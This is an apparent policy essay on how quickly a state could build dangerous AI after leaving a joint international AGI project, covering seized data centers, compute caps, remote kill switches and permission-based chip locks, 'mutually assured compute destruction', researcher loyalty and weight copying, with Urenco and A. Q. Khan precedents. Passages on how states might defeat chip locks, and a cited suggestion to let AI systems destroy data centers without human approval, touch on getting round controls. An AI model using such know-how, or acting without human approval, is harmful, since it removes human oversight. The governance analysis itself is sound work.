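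Finally, AI models can help build their successors by writing training code and running experiments, whereas a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with 15 months for the first half of the progress and three for the second. Gan assumes this acceleration, so the scenario isn't evidence that it will happen. But if something like it does, a member that leaves late with strong models could have a much shorter breakout time than one that leaves early with the same chips.

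### A proposal for a pause

The most direct use of breakout time for AI so far is a proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. It applies the design of the Iran deal to a pause in frontier development. Governments would set the limit low enough that a skilled and well-funded team, starting from permitted models, would still need at least two to three years to build dangerous AI. Dangerous AI means AI that can improve itself without human help or be used to carry out attacks with biological weapons.

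The proposal aims for two to three years mainly because of uncertainty. Its minimum is one year, to give slow institutions time to react, and the rest is a margin for error. A three-year target that turned out to give only one year would still be enough, whereas a one-year target might give only four months. The one-year minimum is admittedly arbitrary, and the twelve-month figure for Iran had no firmer basis. The main support for it is that many organizations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

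Governments could adjust both the models they permit and the number of chips anyone may hold. Permitting a stronger model might leave the same breakout time as permitting a weaker one with twice as many chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, governments would have to lower the limit and might have to order the destruction of models they had previously allowed.

The target is hard to meet. The proposal estimates that AI that fully improves itself is only one to two years away at the current pace, so the best existing models are already too close. It suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But a cheating team could still start from models whose weights anyone can download, which the proposal estimates are six to eight months behind. From there, the team would need roughly one and a half to two and a half years at the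 pace of today's leading labs. Only the upper half of that range reaches the target, and only just. Strict limits on chips would have to add the remaining time.

The proposal makes a mistake about uranium. It argues that AI is harder to predict because progress speeds up near the end, whereas every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work, and having half of what a bomb needs doesn't make the other half come faster. The second 25 kg made from natural uranium does take as much work as the first, but enrichment level is a better measure of how close a country is to a bomb, and progress in enrichment level does speed up near the end. Most of the work comes before 4%, and very little is left at 60%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that Iran had put about 55,330 separative work units (SWU) into its stock of 60% uranium and needed only 564 more to bring all of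 it to weapons grade.

Correcting this helps the proposal. The Iran deal limited low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb, because so much of the enrichment work had already been done. That is a good precedent for limiting AI models that aren't yet dangerous. However, nobody can calculate how much a given model will speed up the development of the next one, as engineers can for enrichment.

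The proposal is for a pause, though, and a joint project is a harder case. Under a pause, everyone stays below the dangerous level, but Forethought's project exists to build AGI, so it could hardly keep its models two or three years short of it. Once the project has passed the dangerous level, a limit on permitted models no longer protects anyone from a defector that has the project's models. The other members would have to lengthen breakout time by limiting what a departing member takes with it: the data centers on its soil, access to the weights, and what its people know.

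### Three kinds of member

How long breakout takes, and even which finishing line makes sense, depends on who leaves. Three cases cover most of the range.

**A large host** has half the project's compute. In Forethought's plan this is the United States, which would probably also keep the developers. If it kept working weights as well, it would match the project's exit-day capability on its first day alone, so its breakout time should instead be measured to the point where it gains a decisive lead over the others. Gan makes the same change for rivals of equal capability, since any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately. The kill switches and divided weights in Forethought's plan are meant for this case. Each founder's leaders could use the switches, and, if the technology allows, decrypting the weights would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If both safeguards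 worked, the large host would have to get its data centers running again and train a new model, so its breakout time could again be measured to exit-day capability.

**A small host** has about 6% of the project's compute, which is what each of the eight non-American founders would have if they split their half equally. The draft treaty would also allow that whole half to be in a single country. The useful finishing lines for a small host are the project's exit-day capability and a fixed dangerous capability, since it has little chance of overtaking a project that keeps advancing. With the same methods, it would need four years to repeat a training run that used all of the project's compute for three months, or one year if the run used only a quarter of that compute. Its breakout time therefore depends heavily on how much of the project's compute goes into a single model, as well as on its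 own share.

**A supplier** hosts little or nothing but controls a step in chip production. The clearest example is the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A supplier that left alone would have a very long breakout time, because controlling one step doesn't give it finished chips. Its exit could still damage the project. Forethought lists several threats such countries could make, including refusing to supply the United States and supplying China instead. So we also need to estimate how long the project would take to replace the missing step. If that takes years, the project's compute will grow more slowly in the meantime, and every other rival can catch up more easily. A supplier could also leave together with a host, which would give the host a better chance of replacing its chips as they age.

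## Data centers on a member's soil

A government that takes over the joint data centers on its territory skips construction, the slowest part of starting an AI program. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, builders began clearing the land in May 2024, and the first building was fully running sixteen months later. By July 2026, the campus had all of its planned power and the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that follows such sites by satellite. Epoch puts the cost at $31.2 billion.

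A host that seized a finished site like this would save about two years of construction and most of that money. It would also hold chips that the other members would no longer let it buy. How much this shortens its breakout time depends on what share of the project's compute it holds and whether the machines will run without the other members' help.

### What a host can train with its share

In the basic calculation, the time a host would need to repeat the project's training run is the length of that run divided by the host's share of the compute. If a run takes the whole project 100 days, a host with half the compute would need 200 days. A host with 6.25%, like each of the smaller founders in Forethought's plan, would need 1,600 days, or nearly four and a half years.

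A real project also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, so the table includes a run that used only a quarter of its compute:

| Host's share of project compute | To repeat a 100-day run that used all of it | To repeat a 100-day run that used a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 days | 50 days |
| 25% | 400 days | 100 days |
| 12.5% | 800 days | 200 days |
| 6.25% | 1,600 days | 400 days |

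In the last column, the host with half the compute finishes in half the time the project took, because it can use twice as many chips as the project did.

These figures overstate the host's capability in some ways, since they assume that it knows the project's methods, gets the run right the first time and uses its chips for nothing else during the whole period. But they also leave out any other compute in the country. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs. A government willing to seize joint data centers would probably be willing to requisition commercial ones too, so the relevant share is all the compute within its reach.

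The figures also leave out gains in efficiency, which help a small host more than a large one. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to train the same model to a third each year, and the small host can use them. It would then finish sooner by delaying its training run. If it waits about 520 days, the run takes about 330 days, and it finishes after about 850 days in total instead of 1,600. The host with half the compute gains nothing by waiting, because its run ends before the improvements amount to much.

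A small host with 6.25% of the project's compute would need 1,600 days to match the project's largest model, but that share can still be a great deal of compute. If the project had sixteen sites the size of Abilene, the host would have one of them. Its million chips would finish a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^27 operations in about four weeks. If a dangerous capability turns out to need only a few times 10^27 operations, the host's share of the total is a very poor measure of the danger.

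### Getting the machines to run

A state that holds a data center may still be unable to use it. The most direct obstacle is a remote lock, for which the chip industry offers some precedent. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that the lithography machines ASML sells to chip factories have remote kill switches, mostly in case someone invades Taiwan. AI chips with an equivalent lock would be useless to a host that lacked permission to run them.

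Signed firmware is a weaker obstacle. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, and a chip with this protection accepts new firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. If the manufacturer stopped signing updates for the host, the host would have old firmware with unfixed faults. The chips would keep working, so this would slow the host more than stop it.

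Spare parts matter mainly to a host with a long run ahead of it. If 5% of the chips fail each year and the host can't replace them, the 200-day run takes 203 days, while the 1,600-day run takes about 1,810 days, or seven months longer than planned. The 5% rate is only an illustration, but other rates would show a similar contrast.

Vendor support matters because these machines are difficult to keep running. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips that draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and must be cooled by liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips. The technicians who look after the pumps and chillers may well live in the host country and stay. The chipmaker's engineers would probably leave, and the host would have to diagnose faults without them. That seems more likely to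 delay the host by months than by years.

If the project trains one model across several countries, the software at each site is designed to exchange data constantly with the other sites. A host that keeps one site would have to divide the work differently before it could start training. If the project instead keeps each run in a single place, the host of that place would avoid this obstacle and get a network already built for the largest run in the world.

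### Building more

The host can also add to what it seized. xAI set the four-month record for a frontier build with Colossus 1, which it finished in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI. That site was well below a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) reports that the twelve-month plan for a gigawatt site is for its successor, Colossus 2. Most builds are slower. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that build times in Epoch's data range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

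These build times leave out most of the time spent choosing a site, arranging power and ordering chips, because Epoch AI dates the start of a project from the first visible land clearing or construction. They also describe American sites. Another government could waive its own permit rules, but it would still need enough electricity. Microsoft's planned 3.3-gigawatt Fairwater site would use about 0.5% of America's generating output, 2.5% of Japan's, 5% of France's and 9% of Britain's. A one-gigawatt site would therefore use almost 3% of Britain's output, which is possible but would noticeably affect other electricity users.

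To see how much construction helps, take the host with 6.25% and let it build a new site with three times as many chips as it seized. It trains on the seized chips while it builds, and then on everything:

| New site ready after | Time to repeat the project's 100-day run |
|---|---|
| 4 months | about 490 days |
| 12 months | about 670 days |
| 3.6 years | about 1,390 days |
| Never | 1,600 days |

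The four-month row is optimistic for a site this large. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and having a product. But even in the twelve-month row, construction cuts the host's time by more than half, so the other members can't ignore it just because the seized share is small.

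The last row shows what happens if the other members cut off the chip supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware. The host could still pay for the buildings and cooling, which make up the remaining third, but it would have little computing hardware to put in them.

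The host could try to make its own chips. China has a far larger chip industry than most possible members, and years of export controls have encouraged it to make its own. Yet in November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. A smaller country starting from nothing would do much worse. So if the cutoff holds, building times hardly matter, and the host's breakout time again depends on what it seized.

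### Spreading the sites

The simplest protection is to cap the share of the project's compute that any one member hosts. The cap is the time a run would take on all of the project's compute, divided by the breakout time the members want. For a 100-day run and a breakout time of two years, the cap is 100 / 730, or just under 14%.

Nine founders with equal shares would each have 11% and a breakout time of 900 days. Forethought's plan deliberately gives the United States half, which means a breakout time of 200 days. It does so partly because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there than in the other likely founding countries, and partly because the United States would otherwise be less likely to join. The plan therefore protects the project against every founder except the one most able to leave. Equal shares have a weakness too, because three of the nine founders could leave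 together and would need only 300 days.

A bigger problem with spreading compute is that a share of the total may be the wrong thing to limit. Epoch estimated that the largest training run two years ahead would need about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, and that Fairwater alone would have room for twice that. Its best guess was that companies would keep training each model at one site, because links between sites add points of failure. One very large site may also be cheaper than five smaller ones, if only because the builder needs one set of approvals. If a joint project also trained each model at one site, the country hosting that site would have all the compute used in the run and could repeat it in 100 days, even if the site held only a small part of the project's total compute.

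To get the protection, the project would have to split the training run itself between countries and accept the lower reliability. Splitting the run would also make it easier to use spare power wherever it is available. The project could also keep its largest site in the country it trusts most, though the members may not agree on which country that is.

A cap on hosting would have to cover private data centers as well. The nearest precedent is an American rule from January 2025 that limited exports of computing power to most countries. The government had rescinded it by July, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Counting data centers would also take work. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A joint project could require its members to provide better records than outsiders can get from satellite images,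 but members might be reluctant to list data centers that their armed forces use.

### Kill switches that every founder can use

The kill switches in Forethought's plan are meant to counter an American seizure. It seems essential that each founder can use them without a vote, because the other members could never outvote the United States.

But giving every founder a switch also creates risks. Any of the nine governments could halt the project, or threaten to, over an unrelated quarrel. A defector that still had access could shut down everyone else's machines on the day it left, which would help it far more than the data centers it had seized. The members would need a way to remove a departing member's access immediately without letting a majority lock out a member that had done nothing wrong, and the plan doesn't specify one.

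An ordinary off switch also works only if its signal reaches the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" message to chips that are in an unknown place and disconnected from the internet. Chips in Petrie's design therefore stop unless they keep receiving permission.

### Chips that need permission to continue

In Petrie's design, each AI chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, and each keeps a count of how much work it may still allow. The count starts at zero when the chip powers on, and it falls with every operation.

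To raise the count, the block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip. The authorizer signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a license. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to the count. The random number is different every time, so an old license cannot be reused. When the count reaches zero, the block stops doing its operation, and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

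A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a percent of the chip.

A license would last long enough to outlast a break in communications, perhaps several days. A host that seized the machines could use them for roughly that long. With seven-day licenses, a host whose run needed 200 days could complete at most 3.5% of it. Shorter licenses would reduce that share but make it more likely that a cut cable would shut down a compliant site.

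The design can also require several independent parties to cooperate to issue a license. Suppose each license required six of the nine founders. If one left, the other eight could keep licensing each other's chips and refuse to license the leaver's. If four left, the remaining five would be one short, and every data center in the project would stop within days, including those of the five who stayed. A high threshold protects each member from the others but makes the project depend on most of them staying.

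### Third countries and compute destruction

The fullest proposal for keeping data centers out of a defector's hands is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold back the runaway phase of AI self-improvement, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries keep building data centers during the agreement, so they could race much faster than before if it collapsed. The plan addresses this risk with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the data centers the other has built since the agreement began and knows that the other can respond in the same way.

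Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, explains the two methods in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the first, American chips need a regular code from China, called a continue message, to keep running, and Chinese chips need one from the United States. Either country can stop sending it. In the second, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the agreement breaks down, each side can send troops to the other's data centers, where the staff would presumably wreck their own chips before the troops arrived.

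The second method relies on location because governments can be surer of which country a building is in than of whether someone has found a way to defeat an electronic lock. Kokotajlo also wants the destruction to cause as few deaths as possible. Chinese missiles hitting data centers in Northern Virginia could easily start a world war, while soldiers entering a site in Mongolia might not. Kokotajlo expects some third countries to volunteer in return for money, a share of the data centers or a say in how AI develops, and suggests choosing another country if Canada declines.

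Neither side would lose everything. Each would keep a reserve in "cold storage", out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, gives the figures:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040, in the scenario | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

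The reserve returns everyone to the old balance of power, which was very uneven. After the destruction, China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from more than half as much. China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out the threat, even if the United States had clearly cheated.

### The objections and the replies

Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but doubts that the threat would work. It first questions how quickly anyone would notice a violation. A few days might be too slow, because by then the cheater could have finished, copied its new models and methods to somewhere safe, or tampered with the monitoring.

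In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo answers a question about detection by citing the plan's rule that all frontier research must be public. Research data centers would post their logs online as the work happened, where rival companies and foreign governments could read them. A dangerous experiment would then come to light much sooner than under monthly inspections, which give a cheater a whole month between visits. This is a good reply to the worry that inspectors are slow or easy to fool. Public logs help less if a government falsifies them, so the plan also needs monitoring equipment that the government can't corrupt.

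Forethought also doubts that the data centers could be destroyed quickly enough. The cheater could fly in troops to defend them, and could have disabled the electronic locks beforehand. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centers. It adds that the plan gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe's data centers were divided between places near the United States and places near China, neither the United States nor China could destroy them all, and each would have to trust the other to destroy the rest.

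Kokotajlo's main protection against a failed lock is to use both methods, so that a cheater must both defeat the electronics and hold a site next to its rival. Kokotajlo expects difficult bargaining over who may destroy what, and thinks it quite plausible that the countries would fail to agree.

Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would actually destroy a cheater's data centers. Fear of retaliation, which deters a first strike with nuclear weapons, would here deter the victim from punishing the cheater. If the United States cheats and China destroys the United States' data centers, China loses its own as well, at a huge and immediate economic cost. If China does nothing, it keeps them and can join the race. The destruction would probably have to go beyond data centers, since a cheater with working chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, and destroying those too would mean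 destroying much of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be enormous and says that it should be, because governments would be tempted to use a less damaging threat in every trade dispute. They would use a highly damaging one only against something even worse, such as a rival about to gain overwhelming power. If the other countries decide that the danger is too small to justify the damage, Kokotajlo argues, then it is probably smaller than the danger the world faces now.

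That last step depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo names bad judgment by regulators as the team's greatest concern. A country that moved gradually might never do anything on a single day that was alarming enough to justify wrecking the economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, argues that the plan describes the standoff over compute in detail but has no procedures for making decisions. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's computing power with nobody able to intervene.

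Forethought leans toward a different plan, in which countries stop building data centers and let AI advance through better software. A defector would then have less hardware to seize. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can destroy an algorithm once people know it.

### Compute destruction inside a joint project

Plan A binds separate national programs. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, the AI models still come from existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba. Applying Plan A to a joint project is an inference, and the result seems to depend on which state leaves.

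The threat to disable a seized site should work better against a small host than it does in Plan A. If a member with 6.25% of the compute seizes its site and the others disable it, they lose only that 6.25%. The leaver can't disable their sites in return, as long as they have removed its access to the switches. Because the others would lose so little compute, there is not much doubt that they would carry out the threat.

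If the United States seized its half of the project and the other members shut that half down, they would lose half of the project at once, and probably the rest if the Americans still had access to a shutdown switch. China faces a similar choice in Plan A. The equivalent of cold storage would be the compute each country owns outside the project. Most of the world's AI compute is American, so the United States would still be well ahead of its former partners if all the joint sites were shut down.

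The project could reduce this problem by putting the American half in a third country, such as Canada, but the United States would then have less reason to join. Kokotajlo notes that Mongolia and Canada would gain real power over the chips on their soil, and in a joint project one of them might be tempted to use it. The safest choice would be a country with plenty of electricity and few people who could train a frontier model, though it could still threaten to hand the site to someone else.

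### How ready the locks are

Petrie's off-switch is still a design and would have to be built into a future generation of chips, so chips already in data centers would not have it. Petrie earlier proposed a version that runs on the security hardware in existing chips, as the fastest route to such a lock, but warns that it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. Even the newer design is meant mainly to resist a well-funded private group. Resisting a government that has the chips in its possession is harder, and Petrie lists it as the more ambitious goal, but this is the case a joint project has to worry about.

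Rival governments would also have to trust the lock. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect existing commercial designs to fall short of what those governments would need. Chipmakers rush to release products, their customers can't easily judge how secure a chip is, and nobody designed these features for a dispute between states. A government might also suspect that the country that designed the lock had left itself a backdoor.

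Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a stopgap standard built from existing technology. Given more time, countries could design a lock together and make each other justify every choice. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each of two blocs could supply its own security processor, and the device would shut down whenever the processors disagreed. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% of the device's cost to 10%.

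Inspectors would also have to check that factories built the locks correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a factory slipped in 1,000 faulty devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. They would almost certainly find one if there were 10,000, which is about the number Petrie's design is meant to protect against.

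In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten, whose author had recently recommended grants to groups working on the monitoring technology for Plan A, estimated that the technology would be ready in one to two years. That estimate covers equipment that shows what a data center is doing. A lock that a government can't defeat on its own soil is harder to build, and chips containing it would then have to replace those already installed. A joint project that opened in 2027 would probably fill its first data centers with chips that anyone holding them could run, so its early protection would come mostly from where it put the chips.

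## People, methods and model weights

A seized data center is much less useful without people who know how to train a model in it. A departing member also needs the project's methods and would want a copy of the project's best model. Researchers will go home only if they decide to or their government makes them. Those who leave take the methods with them, because nobody can remove what they remember. The project can lock up the model's weights, but it loses control of them if anyone succeeds in copying them even once.

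### What the researchers know

Much of what a leading researcher knows is tacit, meaning it comes from experience and isn't captured in documents. Someone who has been through several large training runs may sense from a few odd readings that a run is about to fail, but struggle to write down why. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), a physicist's essay, describes such knowledge as traditionally spreading through apprenticeship, practice and correction, often over a long collaboration. A member therefore can't get it just by copying the project's documents, and needs its engineers to work in the project for a while.

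Few people have enough of this knowledge to lead a frontier training run. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the compute for one. That is one executive's guess, but other evidence also suggests the group is small. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had drawn heavily on the research team Google Brain. Knowledge spread as key people changed employers or founded rival companies.

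If a small founder's citizens made up 6% of 150 such people, it would have nine of them. That might be enough to lead a run, provided they all went home and their skills fitted together.

Judging by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a country can also train many of the people it needs. The Hoover Institution found that 145 of 271 DeepSeek researchers had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Experience abroad was more common in the core team, where only ten of the 31 people had been at Chinese institutions throughout. China also has a far larger AI industry to train people in than the Netherlands or New Zealand.

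AI may make tacit knowledge easier to pass on. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can work out the unstated knowledge behind experts' decisions by studying those decisions, and then help novices learn it. A member could try this with a record of the choices made by the project's best engineers. Frontier training would be a hard test of the technique, because a bad decision may go unnoticed for weeks and cost millions of dollars.

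### Whether seconded staff would go home

The best evidence on whether researchers return home comes from Chinese scientists in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) found in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that most had stayed. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan followed 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China.

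Sheehan's sample is a better guide than the Hoover Institution's to how many researchers a government could expect back, because it starts with people who were abroad and follows them. The Hoover Institution's figures seem to conflict with Sheehan's, since 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile researchers ended up in China. But everyone in the Hoover sample had contributed to a Chinese company's models, so it was bound to include many who returned.

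Even so, a return rate of one in ten is probably too low for seconded staff. Most of the people Sheehan followed had presumably moved to build a career, whereas secondees have a job to return to and often a family at home. Most secondees would probably return if their government left the project, although the strongest researchers would have the best offers to stay.

Governments can also apply pressure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of a possible American program, warns that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese government is known to exploit family and financial ties. A democratic member would have milder options, such as threatening to ban its citizens from working on AI projects in the United States, as Forethought suggests. Such a ban could hurt even the largest host. If the United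 States took over the joint project, it would keep the American developers but might lose many of the foreign ones.

### Methods and how fast they age

How easily someone can take a method out of the project depends on what the method consists of. A new architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations inside a model, may be just a few equations and some code. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a July 2026 supplement to Plan A, notes that such progress is often easy to memorize. If people regularly enter and leave a research site, the supplement expects them to report most of the site's algorithms to their governments.

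Other methods are harder to take out of the project. Developers train models on huge libraries of practice tasks that software scores automatically, and these libraries are too large to memorize. A defector would need a copy, which it might find on the disks of the data center it seized. Some methods also depend on a particular kind of chip or only help on a very large cluster, so a small host could know how one works and still be unable to use it.

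After the exit, the project keeps improving its methods and the defector no longer sees the results. Suppose, as before, that better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. A defector that learned nothing new would need three times as much compute as the project to train the same model after one year, and nine times as much after two. If it had 6.25% of the project's compute, its older methods would make that equivalent to about 2% after a year. If it found its own improvements at half the project's pace, it would need 1.7 times as much compute as the project after one year and three times as much after two.

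This aging hurts a defector that wants to keep up with the project, but not one that only wants the capability the project had on exit day, because the methods that produced that capability can produce it again. The defector will also keep learning from papers, products and new recruits, which shortens its catch-up time.

### What a copy of the weights gives

A state that leaves with a usable copy of the weights keeps the capability the project had when it left, and can immediately use the model in its companies, laboratories or armed forces. It can also continue training from the copy, which takes much less compute than starting again. The model can help with research and train new staff, replacing some of the colleagues the state lost.

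The weights don't include the training data, the code that produced them or any record of what the researchers tried and abandoned. A defector could therefore use and adapt the model for years without knowing how to build a much better one from scratch. To do that, it would need its own researchers or a model good enough to do their work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers how much such a model might be worth. If each AI improvement sped up later ones enough, the first systems able to do all of AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of compute. The two main obstacles are that the number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once and that each new generation might take months to train. Forethought thinks developers could plausibly work around both.

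Both obstacles would be worse for a host with 6.25% of the compute. The remaining members would also have the same model and fifteen times as many chips, so the copy alone would probably not let the defector overtake the project, though it could if the project were paused.

### Machines the host may not open

Countries have long shared the dangerous technology of uranium enrichment while trying to keep its secrets. The main example is Urenco, an enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands founded in 1971 under the Treaty of Almelo. Its centrifuges now come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns equally with the French company Orano.

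ETC supplies its centrifuges as "black boxes", meaning the plant's operator runs them without access to the technology inside. *Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology* (Habib, Jain and colleagues, 2006) explains that centrifuges need almost no maintenance, so the supplier can seal them off from the host's technicians. Even looking at the parts would not reveal the manufacturing techniques and tolerances that reliable machines depend on, as Glaser (2009) points out in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

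The arrangement applies even to Urenco's own plants. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe a committee of the British, Dutch, French and German governments that must keep ETC's shareholders from obtaining classified information beyond what they need to run plants safely. Exceptions include regulators, who need design details to judge whether a plant is safe, and the workers who build the centrifuges, who have to know something about them.

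Operators also learn a good deal without opening the centrifuges. Glaser lists rotor speed, the output of each machine, most of the principles of cascade design and the skill of running a modern plant.

Urenco has operated a plant in New Mexico since 2010, and according to the Washington Institute, Americans have no access to the technology in it. World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note* reports that the United States still needs a centrifuge of American origin for its national security programs. So hosting the plant hasn't given the Americans a design they can use for that purpose. This was an easy test of keeping the technology from the host, though, because the United States is an ally, already had nuclear weapons and could develop its own centrifuges.

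A black box does little to stop a host that seizes the plant openly. Habib and colleagues report an expert's estimate that a prepared host could rearrange the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium in as little as two weeks. But the host can't easily build a second plant in secret.

For AI, the closest equivalent is a data center that only runs finished models. Its staff could keep the chips working and pass on users' requests without seeing the weights. Training is much harder to seal off, because a run needs constant attention from people who understand it. Plan A is meant to hide part of the process. Researchers could experiment on the models and even train them further, but could not see the weights, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR.

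### How Khan took the designs

Urenco's secrecy failed badly in the 1970s. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work at FDO, a Dutch subcontractor in the centrifuge program, in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) records that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, with his employers' consent but without official clearance. In late 1974 he spent 16 unsupervised days translating documents on the more advanced German centrifuges.

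*Part 1* (2021) of an online series on Khan summarizes a British government file that partly explains how this happened. The three Urenco governments were supposed to jointly approve any worker from another country, but a Dutch security officer failed to tell the joint body about Khan. FDO let him take documents home to translate, and his wife helped him. He walked around the production area with a writing pad, and it later emerged that he had asked colleagues to photograph drawings.

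Khan's loyalties may also have changed after he was hired. The British file contains no sign that he was already planning to steal anything in 1972. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister that September. More careful vetting in 1972 might have found nothing. The British file is only one source, and Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence became suspicious of Khan's questions soon after he started. But vetting might also find nothing on a seconded researcher who was loyal to the joint project until their government left it.

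Khan left for Pakistan on December 15, 1975, with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. From there he kept asking former colleagues for more information. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, 28 months after his departure, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

That is probably faster than Pakistan could have managed alone, but even with the designs it needed years of work. Glaser puts the usual time to develop centrifuge technology at 15 to 20 years and finds that outside help saves only a few. The comparison is loose, because Glaser measures the time to a working pilot plant rather than to a bomb's worth of uranium. Still, it suggests that people who take home a good design may need a long time to make it work. AI methods could transfer faster, since a defector can run copied code without first learning to manufacture precision parts.

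The designs also spread from Pakistan to Iran. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* reports that Khan passed on incomplete designs and parts in the late 1980s and more complete ones in the mid-1990s. Members of a joint AI project would likewise have to consider that a departing member might sell or share what it took.

### When a partner wants the technology for itself

Khan was an outsider whom the partners should never have let in. A 2026 case is closer to a member's exit because it involves Britain, one of Urenco's founders. On June 29, Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked it to help make fuel for military reactors. In *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials expects Britain to build a separate plant with ETC centrifuges and make weapons-grade uranium for its submarines.

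The treaties don't prevent Britain from using the centrifuge technology in its own military plant. The Treaty of Almelo bars members from using the centrifuge process commercially outside the partnership, but a national military plant isn't commercial. It also bars the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but that wouldn't apply to a plant Britain owned. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that when Urenco was founded, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for defense, and that Urenco had to cooperate.

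Britain's partners have one way to stop it. Britain needs centrifuges from ETC, and the Dutch, German or French side could tell its representatives there to vote against supplying them, though the panel doubts that any of the three will.

Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of the models and other intellectual property it produces. The Urenco case suggests that the treaty should also specify whether members may use them for national defense. A clear ban would at least settle whether a member that did so had broken the rules. A defector could still ignore the ban, but it would find it harder to replace something that only the project could supply.

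### Dividing the work and mixing the teams

A joint project could follow ETC and give each person only the information their job requires. One team might prepare data, another design the architecture and a third build practice tasks, with no national team knowing the whole process. A defector would then have to rediscover the missing parts.

If each part of the project belongs to one country's team, every departure leaves one part without its staff. Mixed teams avoid this, but they let each country see more of the work. Suppose the project assigns people to ten teams of 20 without regard to nationality. A member that supplies 6% of the staff would have at least one person in about seven of the teams. If it supplied one complete team instead, it would know one part of the process, and the project would lose all of that team's experience when the member left.

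Mixed teams seem better for ordinary research, since the project has to survive a member state's exit. The project could restrict a few hard-to-replace parts, such as the task libraries, to staff it employs directly. Neither arrangement works well for the people leading the training run, because they need to see how the parts interact and a departing state would most want to bring them home.

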